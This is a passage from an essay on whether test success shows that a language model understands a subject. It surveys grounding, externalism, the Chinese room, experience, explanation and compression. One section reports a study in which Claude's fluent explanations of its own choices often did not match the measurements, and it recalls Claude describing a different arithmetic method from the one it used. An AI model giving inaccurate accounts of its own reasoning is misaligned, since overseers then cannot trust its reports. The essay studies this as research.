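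## What a model that passes has not been shown to have

Suppose a model always recommends safe drug doses for patients unlike any in its training data, in every language a tester tries, and in hospitals with unfamiliar equipment. It meets all three criteria, but some philosophers would still deny that it understands drugs. They might say that its words have no connection to actual drugs, that it has never felt ill, that it can't explain why a dose is safe, or that its theory of how the drugs work is false.

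### Connecting words to things

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a well-known case against language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, although it has never seen either island. Then it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one islander. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

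In the story, Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on text will fail when it has to deal with unfamiliar things. This prediction looks weak now, because a current model, trained on far more than two people's conversations, can give reasonable advice about bears and sticks. But Bender and Koller also made an argument of principle, which later appeared in the "stochastic parrot" paper, that a model might give good advice about bears without ever learning what the word "bear" stands for.

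Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese would go from one definition to the next without ever finding out which word means "horse". Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Language models work with lists of numbers instead of dictionary entries, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that these models face an analogous problem.

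The best reply is that words in the training text are already connected to things. Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) compares two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, a logic student called Luke texts it after reading one short, mistaken article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is about Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Although Luke has never met Peano and his only substantial belief about him is wrong, his word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

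This view is called externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam supported it with the example of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about "water". But the word refers to H₂O here and XYZ there, because those are the liquids each community has been talking about.

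If a language model trains on the article that Luke read, its word "Peano" has the same history as his. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a lack of contact with the world does not in itself prevent a model's words from referring to things. They imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano, most people would accept that his words referred to things.

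*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a speaker borrows a word's reference only by intending to use the word as others do, a view shared by Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism. A model may have no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that children refer to things without thinking about their speech community, so the required intention can't be very sophisticated. They leave open whether a model can have even this simple kind of intention.

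Coelho Mollo and Millière offer another route, human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. If the raters reward true answers, facts about the world have helped shape the model's internal states. But *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that Coelho Mollo and Millière don't say whether such models understand language.

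Their caution is reasonable, because referring to something requires little understanding of it. Luke can refer to Peano without being able to tell him apart from Gödel. Similarly, a model's words might refer to drugs even if the model understood very little about them. Externalism also doesn't refute Bender and Koller's main claim. They asked whether a model can learn the connection between words and things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words are connected to things.

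Brain research gives a reason not to rely too much on consistency. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) argue that the brain's core language system understands only shallowly. It responds similarly to a sentence and to its paraphrases and translations, as the consistency criterion would require. Yet it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog. They hypothesize that people understand deeply only when the language system passes information to other regions, which model objects, places and minds.

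Casto and colleagues compare the brain's language system to early text-only models such as GPT-2, but current models may have developed something closer to the regions outside it. The research also doesn't show that understanding always needs the senses. Some experiments that seemed to show people using sensory and motor regions to understand language failed to replicate, and other results depended heavily on the task.

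### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he produces answers so good that they think he speaks Chinese. But he doesn't understand the language, and Searle argued that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

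Searle's rulebook can include procedures for working out new answers, unlike Block's table of stored replies, so the room could meet all three criteria. If Searle is right, no test score can show that a program understands. He accepted that some machines can understand, since he regarded people as machines, but he thought that brains have causal powers that a program alone doesn't provide.

Defenders of machine understanding usually give the systems reply, which is that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in her brain does.

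Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. The defenders can reply that his head would contain two sets of mental processes, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that asking the English speaker would not reveal what the other understands. Searle's proof then fails, because his own ignorance no longer shows that nothing in the system understands Chinese. But the only evidence that something does is the good answers, and the two sides disagree about whether those are enough.

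Searle said that connecting the room to the world wouldn't help, because characters from a robot's camera would just give him more symbols to shuffle. His later versions of the argument were mainly about consciousness, which helps explain why he rejected this idea. We can't observe other people's consciousness directly either, but we know they have brains like ours, which is a reason to think they have similar experiences. We don't have that reason for a computer, even if it gives good answers.

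### Whether understanding needs feeling

Understanding many subjects does not seem to require feeling anything. A person can understand falling objects without ever having fallen, for example. The case for requiring experience is much stronger for love or grief. Chen and colleagues find it plausible that understanding a grieving person means putting oneself in their place, which requires knowing what grief feels like. A model could predict what mourners say and suggest helpful replies in every culture a tester chose without knowing how grief feels.

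Experience might also matter for less emotional subjects. The Sun has about 1.3 million times the Earth's volume. Someone who knows this number may still learn something from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. Some philosophers think imagining things in this way is essential to understanding.

The best reply is that experience may be a way of acquiring understanding rather than part of it. Perhaps a person can form a good internal model of grief only by grieving, but the model is what makes them understand it. A system that acquired an equally good model by another route would then understand grief too. The feeling of understanding is also unreliable, since people often have it about things they don't understand.

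This reply works better for predicting what a mourner will do than for knowing what the mourner's grief is like. If the claim includes knowing what grief is like, it is false of a model without feelings, however well the model does on tests. Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted way to measure experience, so testers can't check whether a model has any.

### Grasping why

A child whose parents say that faulty wiring caused a house fire knows why the house burned down but may have no idea how wiring could start a fire. Wei (2026) uses this example in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* to separate knowing why from understanding why. In Wei's earlier work, understanding required a second explanation, which explains why the first one is an explanation. Here the second explanation might be that a damaged wire can overheat and ignite the material around it.

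Many philosophers define understanding by this grasp of connections. Stephen Grimm stresses seeing how the parts of something depend on each other. Alison Hills includes being able to give explanations and deal with new cases, and Henk de Regt includes making reliable predictions. James Woodward treats the grasp as an ability to answer "What if things had been different?" questions. The child can say that sound wiring wouldn't have started the fire, but probably can't say whether a fuse would have prevented it.

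The transfer criterion already covers some "what if" questions. For example, a model that works out how an object falls on the Moon has answered what would happen if gravity were weaker. On Woodward's account, a model that passes therefore has part of the grasp needed to understand why. How much more it needs depends on the standard. Wei points out that we might say a child understands why the Earth orbits the Sun after hearing that gravity keeps it there, but we would expect more from an astrophysics student. "The model understands why" is therefore incomplete until someone states the standard, as is "AI understands chemistry".

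None of the three criteria requires a correct explanation, and a model can succeed without one. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested this mainly with Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In one task, the model tried to make ten small programs run faster by changing instructions to the compiler, the software that turns a program into machine code. In the other, it adjusted the training settings of a small image classifier. In each round, the model received some measurements, gave a diagnosis, chose a change and received the result.

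| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training the classifier | 60% | 90% |

If both columns cover the same changes, at least 31% of the changes to the compiler instructions worked even though the explanation didn't match. For one program, the model predicted its change would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. With the classifier, at least 30% of the changes failed even though the explanation matched. The model once correctly identified why training had become unstable, then chose a fix that left the error measure 52% worse.

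Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference came from what the model could observe. Processor measurements reveal little about what happens inside a chip, so the model relied on common advice about compilers, which often works. The classifier's measurements showed the problem clearly but not which remedy would solve it. But the two tasks also differed in other ways, such as how many changes the model could choose from.

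The evidence has other weaknesses. An explanation counted as matching if the measurement moved as predicted, which can happen by coincidence. A correct explanation could also fail if the effect was too small to measure. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty at 10 to 15 points. The program that ran faster did so by at most 1.3%. In a follow-up test on the compiler task, average success rates were only 20% to 33%, so the 72% may depend heavily on the set-up.

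Even so, the results fit the case in which Claude added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. They don't show that the model lacked understanding altogether, because people also act well for reasons they can't give. A chess grandmaster may see the right move before working out why. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977 that healthy people invent reasons for their choices. But people who can't explain a technique may admit it, while the model gave a fluent explanation every time.

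### A false theory can pass

A theory can be consistent, apply to new cases and still be false. Suppose a model has learned that gravity is equally strong everywhere. It gives the same answers in every language. It also succeeds in cities that its training data never mentioned, because gravity varies by less than 1% over the Earth's surface. At a height of 100 kilometres, gravity is about 3% weaker. An object dropped there falls 19.0 metres in two seconds, but the model answers 19.6. A tester who never asks about great heights won't find the error.

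Mistakes in the answer key are harder to catch when the people who wrote it also wrote the model's training texts. If they all believed that a stone ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast, the model could pass by applying the same false rule, even to weights and places that appear in none of the texts. Tests of novelty and transfer depend on someone knowing the right answers, while tests of consistency check only whether the model's answers agree with each other. A tester can check the physics by dropping two stones, but in history or medicine the experts who wrote the training texts may also have written the key.

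Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to be true. Chen and colleagues describe one side's argument that scientists understand the world partly through useful falsehoods, such as planes without friction. The other side replies that the understanding doesn't come from the false parts. EQUATION, for example, ignores air resistance, but the relation it gives between time and distance is nearly true for a falling stone. Requiring perfect truth would mean that Isaac Newton didn't understand the motion of the planets, since Einstein's theory has replaced his. A reasonable standard is that a theory should be accurate enough for the cases named in the claim of understanding. By that standard, the model that treats gravity as constant understands falls near the ground, but not gravity in general.

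### Objections to defining understanding by tests

Critics of the three criteria can argue that a developer could raise a model's test score without increasing its understanding, just as holding a thermometer over a candle raises the reading without warming the room.

Goodhart's law states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This problem can affect the three criteria to different degrees. Developers can train a model directly for consistency and let it practise for tests of transfer. Novelty is harder to train for if the test is to prove a theorem that nobody has proved, because the model has no solution to copy.

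A defender of these tests can answer that Goodhart's law applies to particular tests, which testers can replace. If a developer trains a model to be consistent in 12 languages, a tester can use a 13th. To pass every such test, a developer would have to make the model reliable in any wording, language or condition, which is close to what people wanted in the first place. This is a good answer as long as testers keep inventing tests that developers can't predict. But a defender who gives it also concedes that no fixed set of tests defines understanding.

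A bolder defence is that a system that really has the ability is missing nothing. The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks a student of mathematics should practise the moves until they have mastered them, rather than wait for an "inner light" to go on. Philipp Koralus argues that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about. On this view, someone who agrees that a model would answer every question about drugs correctly, but denies that it understands drugs, has to say what difference the missing thing would make.

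### Why people have the concept

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give a more moderate defence by asking what the concept of understanding is for. People depend on pilots, doctors and mechanics, and need to know whose competence will hold up in unfamiliar conditions. They can rarely watch someone work long enough to find out. But they can ask a mechanic what would happen if a car's thermostat got stuck, and a good answer suggests that the mechanic knows how the engine's parts affect each other. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that people use understanding as a proxy for robust competence, which helps them decide whom to trust and whom to learn from.

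Under one definition, a system understands a subject if it has an internal model of how the subject's parts are related, and this model helps it predict and compress data about the subject. Competence alone doesn't show that a system has such a model, because competence can have other causes. Achilles, for example, was reliably good at fighting mainly because of his strength, speed and reflexes.

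Prediction and compression go together because predictable data take less space to record. If a model gives an outcome a probability of P, recording that outcome takes −log₂ P bits. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Queloz and Beckmann propose that people try to minimise

L(D | M) + λL(M),

where M is the model, λ is the weight given to simplicity, and the two lengths are the same as in Freeborn's compression test.

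For the two programs for falling objects, suppose each measured distance is one of 1,024 equally likely values, so recording it takes 10 bits. LOOK-UP stores 1,000 of these distances. EQUATION has a 200-bit formula that narrows each distance to 16 values, which leaves 4 bits to record per distance.

| Program | Length of the model | Left over for the 1,000 falls in the table | Left over for 1,000 new falls |
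|---|---|---|---|
| LOOK-UP | 10,000 bits | 0 bits | 10,000 bits |
| EQUATION | 200 bits | 4,000 bits | 4,000 bits |

With λ = 1, EQUATION has the lower total for the old falls, 4,200 bits against LOOK-UP's 10,000. LOOK-UP has the lower total only if λ is below about 0.41, which means giving accuracy much more weight than simplicity, as Dr Benchmark might. For the new falls, EQUATION has the lower total whatever the value of λ. Queloz and Beckmann treat doing well on future data as the real goal, with past data used only because people have nothing else to learn from.

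Compression alone doesn't show what a system has understood. Johannes Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary records to three laws that describe how the planets move. A stenographer could also have shortened the records, but shorthand only captures patterns in the notation, so nobody could use it to predict where Venus will be next week. Likewise, a language model might compress its training text by capturing how people write about drugs, how the drugs work, or some of each.

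Novelty resembles one of the signs of understanding that Queloz and Beckmann list, success on hard, unseen cases. Transfer resembles another, correct answers about what would happen if things were different. Consistency isn't on their list, though a system whose answers changed with the wording would hardly be reliable. The list also includes errors that follow a pattern and the ability to explain the principles behind an answer. The three criteria leave out this ability to explain.

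This is a good argument for using the criteria as evidence of understanding, but not as a definition of it. Queloz and Beckmann themselves say that predictive success alone can't establish understanding. And as with the bar exam, signs that are reliable in people may be less reliable in a machine.

A model might also serve only one of the concept's two purposes. If it reliably chooses safe doses but gives wrong reasons for them, a hospital might have grounds to trust its doses, but students shouldn't learn pharmacology from it. Queloz and Beckmann expect AI systems to have "opaque understanding", which allows good predictions but is too complicated to pass on. People favour simple principles because they have to teach others and explain themselves, but a developer who rewards only accuracy doesn't train a model to favour such principles.

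### What more testing could settle

Better tests could resolve much of the dispute about explanations. In the compiler task, a tester could compare how often changes worked with and without matching explanations. If 72% worked in both groups, the explanations probably had little to do with the choices. For a stronger test, the tester could replace the model's explanation with a different one before the model chose, then check whether its choice changed accordingly.

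Testers can also find out which facts a model can learn from text alone. They could train one model on text and another on the same text with pictures, then ask both how unfamiliar objects would look or behave. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) uses the term "relational grounding" for the structure of relations among words or internal states. Tests can reveal a great deal about this structure, but they can't establish referential grounding, the connection to things in the world.

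Suppose developers on Earth and Twin Earth, before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, train identical models on texts that match word for word. The two models end up with the same weights and give the same answer to every question. If externalism is right, "water" refers to H₂O in one model's answers and to XYZ in the other's. To find this difference, someone would have to trace where the texts came from, because neither testing the answers nor inspecting the weights could reveal it.

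More measurements can show that a theory is false, unless a rival theory makes the same predictions about everything observable. We can't yet tell whether a model feels anything, and a higher score on the same kinds of test wouldn't help. Searle already accepts in his argument that a system could get a perfect score.

Testing can't decide whether understanding is an ability, an internal model or something further. Which definition to use depends partly on what it's for. A hospital that only needs safe doses from a model doesn't have to choose one. A medical school that wants the model to teach also needs it to explain things well, and the school can test its explanations directly.
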